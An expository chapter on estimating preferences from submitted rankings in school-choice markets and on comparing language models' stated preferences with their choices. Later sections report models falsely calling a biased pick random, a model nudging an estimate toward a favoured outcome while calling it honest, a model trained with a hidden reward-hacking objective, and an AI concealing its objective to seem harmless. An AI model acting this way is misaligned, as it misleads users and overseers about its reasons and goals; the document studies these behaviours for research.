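Fack and colleagues assume that students choose their lists optimally, which is a strong assumption for applicants and perhaps a stronger one for AI systems. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) replaces it with a weaker requirement called robust equilibrium. For any small amount *ε*, every agent must come within *ε* of its best possible expected payoff once the market is large enough. Agents can make any mistake for any reason, as long as it barely lowers their expected payoff.

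Very few lists need to be truthful under this definition. Artemov and colleagues construct a robust equilibrium in which every applicant violates even weak truth-telling with probability close to one. Only applicants whose scores are very near a cutoff have to be reliably truthful, because they cannot be sure which colleges will admit them. The others usually submit false lists that still rank their favourite feasible college above their other feasible ones.

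Many lists meet that requirement. Suppose an applicant truly prefers colleges 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, and college 1 is out of reach. She could submit 65 different lists, including an empty one, and 21 of them would get her into college 2. One of these is 2, 4, 3, 1, which puts her favourite college last and reverses colleges 3 and 4. Fack and colleagues' model does not allow this kind of reversal, because a student would gain nothing from it.

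Artemov and colleagues prove that the outcome is still asymptotically stable in every robust equilibrium in which each applicant has at least some small probability of submitting a truthful list. The share of applicants who get the same college as they would if everyone were truthful also tends to one. This result is more general than Fack and colleagues' result, which applies to a particular series of equilibria, and it allows for more mistakes.

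### Why size alone is not enough

Outcomes can remain unstable even when mistakes cause only small losses. An agent can miss its favourite feasible option without losing anything, because applying for that option might have made it unavailable.

Artemov and colleagues show this with a market like the earlier three-agent example, except that agent 3 now has higher priority than agent 1 at option b. Agent 1 likes b best, agents 2 and 3 like a best, and all three like c least. Suppose agent 3 lists only c. Agents 1 and 2 then get their first choices, b and a, and agent 3 gets c. Both a and b are in agent 3's feasible set, because it has higher priority than agent 2 at a and agent 1 at b. An observer who assumed stability would therefore infer that agent 3 prefers c to a and b, when it actually likes c least.

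Agent 3 still loses nothing by submitting this list. If it applied to a, it would displace agent 2. Agent 2 would then apply to b and displace agent 1, and agent 1 would apply to a and displace agent 3. Agent 3 couldn't get into b, because agent 2 has higher priority there, so it would end up with c anyway. Its application to a would have raised the cutoffs at both a and b above its own scores.

Making the market larger does not necessarily rule out unstable equilibria. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of each agent and 1,000 places at each option, and every copy of agent 3 lists only c. If one of these copies applied to a instead, it would set off a chain of rejections that continued until every copy of agents 1 and 2 had lost its first choice. The copy that started the chain would still get c, so it gains nothing by applying to a, and the unstable outcome is an equilibrium at any market size.

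Artemov and colleagues rule out such chains by assuming full support, so that agents' preferences and priorities vary widely, and by using the condition that everyone is truthful with some small probability. They prove that, in a large market, cutoffs then barely move when one agent changes its list. An agent missing a clearly better feasible option could therefore get it by submitting a truthful list, so this cannot happen to many agents in a robust equilibrium.

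Ranking agents by the same score at every option also prevents these chains, because an agent can then displace only agents with lower scores, and none of them can displace it in return.

### Evidence from university admissions

Researchers rarely know applicants' true preferences, so they usually cannot tell whether a list is false. Artemov and colleagues draw on three studies in which some mistakes could be identified anyway, because there were pairs of programmes that differed only in that one came with a scholarship. An applicant made a mistake if she ranked the version without the scholarship higher, or applied only to that version.

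| | Applicants who could make this mistake | Applicants who made it | Mistaken applicants whose assignment would change if they corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 4% to 9% |
| Australia | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 1% to 20% |
| Israel | 672 | 130 (19%) | 2% to 8% |

The last column gives ranges because the effect of correcting a mistake depends on preferences the researchers did not observe. In Hungary, between 669 and 1,479 applicants would have had a different assignment, or 0.7% to 1.6% of everyone who could have made the mistake. An earlier paper on the Australian data, Artemov, Che and He (2017), *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, likewise concluded that most of the mistakes did not affect the applicant's assignment.

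These figures show that false lists are common and that this type of mistake is usually harmless. They do not establish that applicants avoid expensive mistakes, because if scholarships are hard to get, even careless applicants will make mostly harmless errors. The Hungarian study provides more direct evidence. In it, Shorrer and Sóvágó found that mistakes were more common when their expected cost was lower, and robust equilibrium requires this kind of relationship. Comparing paired programmes also misses some serious mistakes, such as leaving out a different course that the applicant would have liked better.

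### Predicting choices under new rules

False lists become a serious problem when an observer uses them to predict what agents would do with different options. Artemov and colleagues simulated 1,800 applicants competing for 1,500 places at 12 colleges that all ranked applicants by the same score. They then gave priority over everyone else to disadvantaged applicants, who made up a third of the total and had below-median scores.

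The 2022 version of the same paper describes three kinds of behaviour in the simulation. In the first, everyone ranked all 12 colleges truthfully. In the second, 55% of applicants left out at least one college that they had never been matched with in 1,000 earlier simulations. Only half of the applicants were weakly truthful, but practically all applicants still got their favourite feasible college. In the third, some applicants also left out colleges where they had up to a 30% chance of being matched. Some of them missed out on a better place as a result, and 97% of applicants got their favourite feasible college.

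The researchers compared three ways of predicting where disadvantaged applicants would end up under the new rules. Reusing the submitted lists could predict the wrong college for 40% of them. Estimating preferences from the lists, assuming weak truth-telling, could be wrong for 25%. Estimating preferences from assignments, assuming stability, was wrong for 4.5% when the omissions were harmless and 7.7% when some were harmful.

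Many disadvantaged applicants had left out popular colleges that used to be beyond their reach. The new rules made those colleges feasible, but the old lists didn't show that the applicants wanted them. When applicants made harmless omissions, 91% of disadvantaged applicants got a college they liked better under the new rules, compared with only 78% predicted from the reused lists.

If everyone had been truthful, the lists would have given perfect predictions. The stability-based method would still have been wrong for 4.5% of disadvantaged applicants, because its estimates were not exact.

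The simulation also made prediction easier than it would be in practice. After estimating the effects of recorded features such as distance, Artemov and colleagues added back each applicant's true hidden tastes. This isolated the errors caused by the estimates, but a real observer would not know those tastes and would mispredict many more individual assignments. The 4.5% figure is therefore evidence that the method estimated average preferences well, but it doesn't show how accurately the method would predict what one applicant will do.

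An observer of AI agents could face the same problem when the agents' permissions change. If an agent never requests a tool because it expects the system to refuse, its past requests are little evidence of whether it would use the tool once it had access. The stability-based method could help if other agents with similar objectives had already been able to choose the tool. In the simulation, the choices of applicants with higher scores provided this evidence about the popular colleges.

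### What an AI setting would need

These theorems concern large admissions systems, and no one has proved that they apply to markets of AI agents. Applying them would require at least four things.

**Many agents that differ from one another** Despite its size, an experiment with thousands of copies of a few models resembles the copied three-agent market more than a school district. If the copies have only a few distinct sets of preferences, full support fails, and one agent's choice might still set off a long chain of rejections. Using one common ranking for all options would avoid this.

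**Predictable cutoffs.** Agents need to know their own priorities before they choose, and they need some basis for predicting demand. Demand is easier to predict when there are many agents and they choose independently. With 1,000 independent agents and fixed cutoffs, the chance that the share choosing a given option is more than five percentage points from its expected value is less than 1.4%, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 100 agents, the inequality gives no useful bound on that chance. Copies that favor the same option because they share a prompt are not independent, so demand may remain unpredictable however many there are.

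Neither theory covers immediate acceptance, a mechanism in which each school permanently fills its places with the students who ranked it highest. A student rejected by her first choice may find her second choice already full, so she can gain by listing a safer school first. An AI agent that loses its turn after one failed request has a similar incentive.

Choosing a worse option must cause the agent a real loss by its own objective. A researcher may regard one task as much better than another, but if the agent is nearly indifferent, either choice is consistent with robust equilibrium. This is a limited problem for the estimator, since it should find only a small difference in utility between the two tasks.

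Equilibrium assumes that agents respond to those losses, and making a market larger does not make them better at choosing. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, nine copies of one model competed for six places at server A, so each had a two-thirds chance of finishing its job. Any one of them would have been certain to finish if it had switched to server B, which was empty. If the copies' objective was to finish, each gave up a one-third chance of success, which is far too much for a robust equilibrium. The experiment also fell outside the theory because a lottery determined priority after the copies had chosen.

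An observer cannot tell from the outcome of that experiment alone whether the copies failed to respond to a loss or did not value finishing. Economists can reasonably assume that school applicants care which school they attend, but whether an AI agent cares which outcome it gets may be what the observer is trying to find out. The observer could first test the agent on options whose value to it is already clear, then assume that it responds to losses the same way elsewhere. That assumption could be wrong, and experiments would be needed to measure how often AI agents reach stable outcomes.

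Even if all four conditions hold, the theory covers only false lists that leave the outcome unchanged or nearly so. An AI system might hide its objective by turning down a task it would otherwise choose, because it expects to benefit later from appearing harmless. It would get a worse immediate assignment by its own objective, and an observer using the estimator would mistake the concealment for a real preference. Both theories rule this out by assuming that an agent's payoff depends only on the option it gets and any cost of listing, not on what an observer might learn from its choice.

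## Testing the reports and using what they still reveal

False lists can distort estimates based on the lists while barely changing the assignments. Fack and colleagues use this to test whether lists are truthful. They estimate students' utilities once from the lists, assuming weak truth-telling, and once from the assignments, assuming stability. If the lists are truthful, the two sets of estimates should agree apart from sampling error.

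### What one list reveals

Suppose four schools have cutoffs of 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A student with a priority of 0.5 at every school lists School 1 and then School 3, and gets School 3. An observer's conclusions depend on which assumption they make:

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Weak truth-telling | She prefers School 1 to School 3, and School 3 to Schools 2 and 4 |
| Stability | She prefers School 3 to School 4 |
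| Undominated strategies | She prefers School 1 to School 3 |

Under the third assumption, students list schools in their true order but may leave any of them out. Only weak truth-telling implies that the student prefers School 3 to School 2. She may have left School 2 out because it was beyond her reach.

Under weak truth-telling, the logit model gives her list the probability

exp(*V*(1)) / [exp(*V*(1)) + exp(*V*(2)) + exp(*V*(3)) + exp(*V*(4))] × exp(*V*(3)) / [exp(*V*(2)) + exp(*V*(3)) + exp(*V*(4))]

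The first factor is the probability that she likes School 1 best of all four schools, and the second is the probability that she likes School 3 best of the remaining three. The list-based estimates are the parameter values that make all the submitted lists most probable. This method also assumes that the length of a student's list is unrelated to her tastes.

### The Hausman test

To decide whether the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance, Fack and colleagues use a test that Jerry Hausman published in 1978. The test statistic is

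*T* = (*β*<sub>S</sub> − *β*<sub>W</sub>)′ (*V*<sub>S</sub> − *V*<sub>W</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> (*β*<sub>S</sub> − *β*<sub>W</sub>)

Here *β*<sub>S</sub> contains the estimates from assignments, *β*<sub>W</sub> those from lists, and *V*<sub>S</sub> and *V*<sub>W</sub> are their covariance matrices. With one parameter, *T* is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between their variances. The variances are subtracted because both estimates come from the same students, and the list-based estimate is the most precise possible if the lists are truthful.

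Under weak truth-telling, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters. With one parameter, *T* exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time. If the utility model is correct and the outcome is stable, a *T* too large to attribute to chance indicates that some students' lists violate weak truth-telling. The test does not show which students' lists do so, or why.

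In Fack and colleagues' simulations, the test rejected truth-telling in all 500 markets with capped lists, but in only 37% of markets where each extra entry carried a tiny penalty. The list-based estimates were unreliable in both kinds of market, so failing to reject truth-telling is weak evidence that lists are safe to use.

### The Paris study

Fack and colleagues applied the test to 1,590 students who sought places at the 11 high schools in southern Paris for the 2013–14 school year. Students could list up to eight schools and listed 6.6 on average. Of these students, 99% got a place in the district and 56% got their first choice.

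The researchers first looked for signs that students were leaving out schools they could not get into. Almost all students with priorities above the cutoff for each of the four most selective schools listed that school. Below the cutoff, the share fell rapidly. Students with better grades might like selective schools more, but that alone would not explain why the decline began at the cutoff. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for distance and exam scores. Students could also have predicted the cutoffs, because they were similar to the previous year's.

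The table shows some of the estimates, in kilometres of travel relative to School 1. The last column combines the assignments with the order in which students listed schools.

| | From lists | From assignments | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 3 | −2.12 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| School 8 | 1.59 | 4.46 | 4.27 |
| School 10 | 7.84 | 7.25 | 6.44 |
| School 11 | 5.35 | 7.28 | 5.61 |

The Hausman test rejected weak truth-telling (*p* < 0.01). The problem is clearest for School 8, a fairly small school that 61% of students left off their lists, which lowered its list-based estimate. Applying the one-parameter formula to School 8 alone, with variances taken from the published confidence intervals, gives a *T* of about 41.

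The evidence on School 11, the most selective school, is less clear. The combined estimate of 5.61 is close to the list-based one, and its confidence interval, from 4.98 to 7.33, only just includes the estimate from assignments.

Fack and colleagues then checked how well each set of estimates fitted the data. In simulated admissions, the estimates from assignments correctly predicted the school of 38% of students, compared with 22% for the estimates from lists. The list-based estimates also predicted cutoffs that were much too low at the most popular schools. This comparison favours the stability-based method because it was designed to fit assignments.

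However, the stability-based estimates also predicted the students' lists better. On average, they gave a 62% probability to the order in which a student had ranked her top two schools, compared with 55% for the list-based estimates. For the order of a student's full list, the figures were 2.5% and 1.2%. These are low, but a random ordering of six schools would be right only 0.14% of the time. Over half of the students had an infeasible school among their top two, so their assignments gave no direct information about how they ranked that pair.

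### The Swedish replication

*Beyond Truth-Telling: A Replication Study on School Choice* (Andersson, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Swedish data and rejected weak truth-telling in 45 of 57 datasets. Earlier drafts reported different totals, and the handbook chapter by Che and colleagues cites one of them, 66 of 75.

In the January 2024 draft, the test rejected truth-telling in 52 of 58 datasets from 16 school districts. Lists could be any length in 54 of the datasets, so caps cannot explain most of the rejections. The test rejected truth-telling in 31 of the 33 datasets with more than 500 students and in 21 of the 25 smaller ones. We would expect this pattern if untruthful lists were common and the test sometimes missed them in small samples.

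The utility model in that draft included a value for each school, the distance to it and whether it was the nearest, but not students' grades or family background. Leaving out important features could make the two sets of estimates differ even if every list was truthful.

### What the test can miss

The Hausman test checks the utility model and the students' behaviour together. The logit model assumes, for example, that a student's hidden tastes for different schools are independent. If students who like one music school also tend to like another, the model is wrong, and the two methods may err in different ways because they use different comparisons. Che and colleagues warn that a rejection may then show only that the less restrictive method fits better.

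The test needs a utility model because, without one, weak truth-telling and stability both perfectly fit any student who got a place. We can give the schools on her list utilities that fall from top to bottom, and give all unlisted schools lower utilities. Deferred acceptance gave her the highest-ranked feasible school on her list, which is also her favourite feasible school under these utilities. The test works only because the model assumes that students with the same recorded features draw their tastes from the same distribution.

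The test also misses lies that change the outcome, which is a serious problem when testing AI systems. Suppose a system prefers task a to task b but always lists b first, so it gets b whenever b is open. Both methods then rank b above a, so they agree and the test does not reject.

An experimenter can also give an AI system a random priority and announce it before the system submits its list. A truthful list should not depend on priority, as long as priority carries no information about what the options are worth. If a low priority makes the system leave out an option more often, at least some of its lists violate weak truth-telling. This check needs no utility function, but a system that always submitted the same false list would pass it.

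The second option is to compare the lists with choices the system makes directly. In the invented example with 300 episodes, the utility of a was 1.10 higher than that of b. Suppose those outcomes came from direct choices, and in 200 separate episodes the same model submitted lists that put b above a 60% of the time. From the lists, we would then estimate that the utility of a is 0.41 lower than that of b. Because the two estimates come from independent episodes, we add their variances instead of subtracting them, and *T* is about 48. The model's lists and choices clearly differ, but the test does not show which better reflects its objective.

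### Bounds from undominated strategies

Even when observers cannot trust the omissions in a list, they may be able to trust the order of the options on it. The undominated-strategies assumption gives limits on how often an agent prefers one option to another:

*P*(lists a above b) ≤ *P*(prefers a to b) ≤ 1 − *P*(lists b above a)

Suppose an AI system lists a above b in 50% of episodes, lists b above a in 20%, and leaves out at least one of them in the other 30%. Then it prefers a to b in 50% to 80% of episodes, so in the logit model the utility of a is between 0 and 1.39 higher than that of b.

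Economists call conditions like these moment inequalities. To estimate utilities from them, Fack and colleagues calculate how far the shares predicted by each possible set of parameter values fall outside the limits. Predictions inside the limits carry no penalty, so many sets of values may fit equally well, and the result is a range. In Paris, the ranges from the inequalities alone were too wide to be very useful.

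Fack and colleagues therefore combined the inequalities with the assignments by also requiring the predicted number of students at each school to match the actual number. The last column of the Paris table shows the results. In the simulations with capped lists, the combination improved precision only slightly, lowering the standard deviation of the estimate for School 3 from 0.58 to 0.57.

The combination also tests stability. If the outcome is stable and students rank their listed schools in true order, some set of parameter values should satisfy all the conditions, apart from sampling error. In Paris, the test did not reject stability at the 5% level. This is only modest support for stability, because current methods for moment inequalities produce wide ranges and can easily miss a violation.

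The assumption fails if agents arbitrarily rank the options they cannot get. A language model might just copy the order in the prompt. Shuffling the options in the prompt would stop this copying from favouring any one option, but the arbitrary rankings would then look like indifference.

### Combining partial orders

*Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, by Lixiong Li and Ismaël Mourifié, presents a method that uses lists and outcomes without a utility function. Each assumption about behaviour gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Li and Mourifié combine these orders and infer further rankings from them, so that if an agent prefers x to y and y to z, it must also prefer x to z.

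In the earlier example, an applicant listed programmes 2, 3, 4 and 5 and got programme 4, when 5 and 6 were also feasible. If she ranked the listed programmes in true order, she prefers 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. If the outcome is stable, she also prefers 4 to 6. Together, the two assumptions imply that she prefers programmes 2 and 3 to programme 6, which neither implies alone. Her ranking of 5 against 6 remains unknown.

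Li and Mourifié also introduce a weaker assumption for applicants who rank hopeless options carelessly. These applicants need only avoid dominated strategies among the options they think they might get. The researcher needs to know only some of those options, perhaps from past cutoffs. With an AI system, the experimenter could state in the prompt which options are within reach.

Many complete rankings usually fit the same partial order, so the method predicts a range of outcomes under new rules. Li and Mourifié used it to study university admissions in Chile, where women are underrepresented in science and engineering. They found that giving more weight to school grades and less to entrance exams could narrow the gender gap in admissions, especially among students with high scores. They did not have to assume that priority is exogenous, an assumption they consider fragile.

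For an AI system, this approach could give a partial ranking of options from a single list and outcome, but not the strength of the preferences. It also treats preferences as fixed, but a language model may choose a over b in one episode and b over a in the next. Chaining preference relations from different episodes could produce a cycle, in which the model seems to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. To avoid this, the observer could chain relations only within an episode or fit a random utility model to the choice frequencies.

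### Learning from lotteries

Lists can reveal more when applicants do not know their priorities. If a lottery will decide a student's priority after she submits her list, she has to use the same list for every possible draw, and some false lists could lose her a place she wants.

*Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* (Che, Hahm and He, 2024) gives an example with three schools that all use the same lottery number. School *a* always has the highest cutoff and school *c* the lowest. A student prefers *b* to *a* and *a* to *c*. Whenever *a* is open to her, so is *b*, so she can leave *a* off her list or put it last without risk. But she has to put *b* first, because with some draws she would otherwise get a school she likes less. From her list, an observer can infer that she prefers *b* to both *a* and *c*, but not how she ranks *a* against *c*.

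Che, Hahm and He turn this reasoning into a general method. They use the submitted lists to simulate the lottery and assignment many times, recording each student's feasible schools and the school she gets in each draw. They infer that she prefers that school to her other feasible schools, then chain these inferences together across draws. They do not need to know the actual lottery numbers.

For example, suppose there are six schools, a to f, and a student submits the list e, d, c, b. The simulated draws give these results:

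| Probability | Feasible schools | School she gets | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | d, e | e | e over d |
| 30% | a, b | b | b over a |
| 25% | a, b, c | c | c over a, c over b |
| 5% | b, e | e | e over b |

She prefers e to b and b to a, so we can infer by chaining that she prefers e to a, even though no draw made both feasible. We can't infer that she prefers e to c, although her list has them in that order, because no draw or chain of draws compares them. We know nothing about f.

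The method extends the robust-equilibrium result of Artemov and colleagues to lotteries. In a large market, nearly all students should get their favourite feasible school whichever draw occurs. This requires a strategy-proof mechanism, so the method is unsuitable where a cap on list length affects many students.

Real applicants may ignore unlikely draws, so Che, Hahm and He can restrict the method to the most likely ones. In the example, using only the most likely 95% would exclude the last draw, so the observer could no longer conclude that she prefers e to b or to a. They choose how many draws to include by testing which version fits the data.

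They applied the method to high schools in Staten Island, New York, and predicted the effects of reforms that would make admissions depend less on grades and home address. Among other outcomes, they measured the racial gap in the share of Black or Hispanic students at students' assigned schools. Estimates based on weak truth-telling predicted half the reduction in this gap that the new method predicted. Even the new method predicted only modest effects.

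An experimenter could give an AI system a stronger incentive to rank its options truthfully. Suppose the system ranks six options, which form 15 pairs. A lottery then picks one pair, with each equally likely, and the system gets whichever of the two it ranked higher. If the system cares which option it gets, only a complete truthful ranking is optimal, because each pair in the wrong order has a one-in-15 chance of giving it the option it likes less. The experimenter must draw the lottery after the system submits its ranking. For the basic stability-based estimator, by contrast, the system should know its lottery number before it submits its ranking.

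All of this depends on the system responding to the risk that a false list will get it a worse outcome, and human subjects do not always respond to that risk. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) found that misreporting was common under deferred acceptance, and no less common than under two mechanisms that can reward it. A language model might produce the ranking that seems most acceptable, regardless of the lottery.

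The method would not detect this. In each simulated draw, the system gets the highest feasible option on its list, so the inferred preferences can never contradict the order of that list. The method selects which parts of the list to treat as truthful, assuming that the system would avoid errors that worsen its outcome.

The experimenter would therefore have to test that assumption separately. One way is to give the system a goal that makes some options clearly better than others, then vary the chance that each pair comes up. If the system takes the consequences of its errors into account, it should make fewer errors on the pairs that are more likely to come up. Even then, it might do this when following an assigned goal but not when ranking options by its own objective.

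## Language models' statements compared with their choices

Researchers who compare a language model's statements with its choices usually write the list of options themselves. Every option is feasible and no other agent competes for it, so a gap between what the model says and what it chooses can't come from misjudging its chances of getting an option. The gap can have several other causes, and its size depends heavily on how the researchers ask.

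### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models which of two principles they favoured, then gave them concrete situations in which each option matched one of the principles. The study used 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases. For each question, Gu and colleagues measured the difference between how often a model favoured a principle in general and how often it followed that principle in the concrete cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

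These averages probably overstate the gap. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation increases it. A model that answered ten general and ten concrete questions by tossing a fair coin would have an average difference of about 0.18. The averages also include some deviations that are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although accepting one death to save five does not require accepting two. Wang and colleagues object that the concrete cases were hypothetical too, so the model never faced the consequences of a choice.

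*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the result of such a comparison depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. The study tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model first compared the values in pairs, which produced its stated ranking. It then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, which produced its revealed ranking. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

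When models had to pick a side both in comparing values and in resolving dilemmas, the correlation between their stated and revealed rankings varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7 when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the value comparisons and those answers were left out of the ranking. Forced answers had apparently mixed firm preferences with arbitrary picks. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models were neutral so often that few choices remained from which to build a revealed ranking, so this drop does not show that they acted against their stated values.

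Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved Claude models' choices further away.

### Stated and fitted costs in medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues' medical study, described earlier, compares statements with choices more directly because both concern the same quantity. They asked each model how heavily it weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision, both in general and for particular cases. They then checked how often these stated weights, combined with the model's own probability of illness, implied the decision it had made, and repeated the check with weights fitted to the decisions. The last column shows the fit when the prompt also included the model's own probability.

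| | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

When GPT-5 with minimal reasoning stated how bad each kind of error was, its answers predicted its decisions less accurately than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time because there were three possible decisions. The models tended to overstate how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm, compared with the weights their choices implied.

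The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions. A good fit is also easy to get when a model nearly always makes the same choice. Some models deferred in almost every case of certain kinds, and a deferral cost near zero explains that behaviour regardless of how the model weighs illness. The low scores for stated costs are therefore better evidence than the high scores for fitted costs.

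### Answers in different formats

A model can also express different preferences in two formats that both ask for them. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied five families of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In the short format, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and Nair and Wang inferred which of 301 values those choices favoured. In the long format, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of their own preferences, and GPT-4o identified the values in each argument.

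The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated. Models trained to follow instructions or human preferences were somewhat more consistent than their original versions. Length also mattered within the long format, where rankings based on 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings based on five. Part of the disagreement may come from GPT-4o's labelling, and the results may not hold for larger models.

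In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave language models 24 personas, with instructions about how much to value their own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment. The language models then completed 15 standard tests of such preferences and played three games in which these aims conflicted. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the language models played. Statistical models fitted to play in one game did help to predict play in the others, which suggests that some tendencies carry over between games even when the standard tests do not detect them.

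### Three explanations of a gap

A model's statement may differ from its choices because the statement is dishonest, because the model has no access to its own tendencies, or because no single preference lies behind either answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the agent considers most probable. These definitions help separate the first two explanations. If a model would choose option A but expects to choose option B, saying B is honest but untruthful. If it expects to choose A but says B, its answer is both untruthful and dishonest.

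The three explanations predict different results in further tests:

| | False report | No access | No single preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices under new wordings and orders | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| Reports when there is less reason to conceal | Become more accurate | Stay inaccurate | Show no steady improvement |
| The model's reasoning before it answers | May contain the correct answer | Does not contain it | Contains different answers at different times |

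More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. It might have a firm preference between some options and none between others, and misreport only the firm preference.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence of false reports. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked the same models to pick randomly between two activities. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models picked the activities they had said they preferred more often. The models mostly told the user that the pick was random, even in some cases where a summary of their reasoning indicated that they had deliberately picked the activity they preferred. In those cases, the models had the correct explanation available but gave a different one. Their stated preferences predicted their choices, but they made false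 statements about how they chose.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. Models had to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, knowing that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started with 54 million spots and revised its estimate down in steps to 36 million, where any estimate below 40 million would trigger the good donation. In its summarised reasoning, it repeatedly described the estimate as honest. This could be a false report, or the model may have been unable to detect the donation's influence on its estimate. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good donation, so models can sometimes describe such influence accurately.

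An example from Gu and colleagues looks more like a model lacking access to the reasons for its choices. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive of two partners when the prompt called it Peter, and the richer one when the prompt called it Kate. It attributed the second choice to compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed about the person choosing. The explanation alone doesn't rule out an untruthful report, because training to avoid stereotypes could also lead a model to leave out gender.

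To find out whether a model has a preference at all, researchers need to measure both its statements and its choices more than once. If its choices are inconsistent across repetitions, its statements cannot predict them well. Suppose a model's stated rankings correlate at 0.6 across repetitions and its revealed rankings correlate at 0.5. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation between a stated and a revealed ranking is only √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.55, even when both reflect the same preferences. Nair and Wang found this kind of instability in OLMo 7B, whose long answers gave inconsistent rankings even when the prompt stayed the same. Its weak correlation between formats is therefore poor evidence of concealment.

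### Asking a model about a known objective

In most of these studies, the researchers had to infer the model's preferences before they could judge its statements. They have a better standard of comparison if they train the model towards an objective themselves. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 3.3 70B. Training had given one version a hidden objective related to exploiting biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers asked both this version and the ordinary one 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives, reward hacking and trained behaviours.

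The ordinary version falsely confessed on four of the 22 questions. For example, it agreed that it had a hidden objective and that its training had taught it to conceal information about its motivations. The researchers concluded that both versions were unreliable at describing themselves.

An admission is therefore weak evidence unless researchers know how often an ordinary model makes the same one. If both versions say yes when asked whether they have a hidden objective, the answer doesn't help tell them apart. The ordinary version also agreed that it pursued whatever it believed reward models rate highly. That claim is harder to call false, since some training methods do train models to produce what reward models rate highly.

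A model that denies having the objective it was trained towards may be concealing it or may be unable to identify it. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train one copy of a model to pursue an objective and another to pursue the same objective and deny having it. If the first copy described the objective accurately and the original model did not claim to have it, training towards the objective would have been enough to enable a model to report it. The second copy's denial would then be more likely to mean that it was concealing the objective than that it could not identify it, although the extra training might also have damaged its ability to do so.

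### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could summarise a model's answers. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Their random utility model gives every outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*):

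*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula resembles the logit, but the random part is normally distributed and its size can vary between outcomes.

Larger models' answers fitted a utility function better. The fitted utilities also showed unintended preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may, when asked directly, deny valuing one country's people above another's.

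A good fit shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but the questions are hypothetical. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities affect what models do. The utilities they estimated for seven models correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used for fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks in a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

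Other language models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models writing the entries could do better, since entries written after an explicit request for effort won 77% of the time against entries written without one. They also did worse when the outcome was a generically harmful cause, so they did not ignore the outcome altogether.

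This is a serious problem for treating the fitted utilities as objectives, but a less serious one for estimating preferences from choices in general. A model may work equally hard for any acceptable prize and still choose between prizes when it can.

### Choices between tasks

Wang and colleagues' task experiments come closer to real choices, because the models had to do the tasks they picked. The 20 models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. All the models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 Elo points, or a utility difference of about 1.8 in the units of the logit model, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

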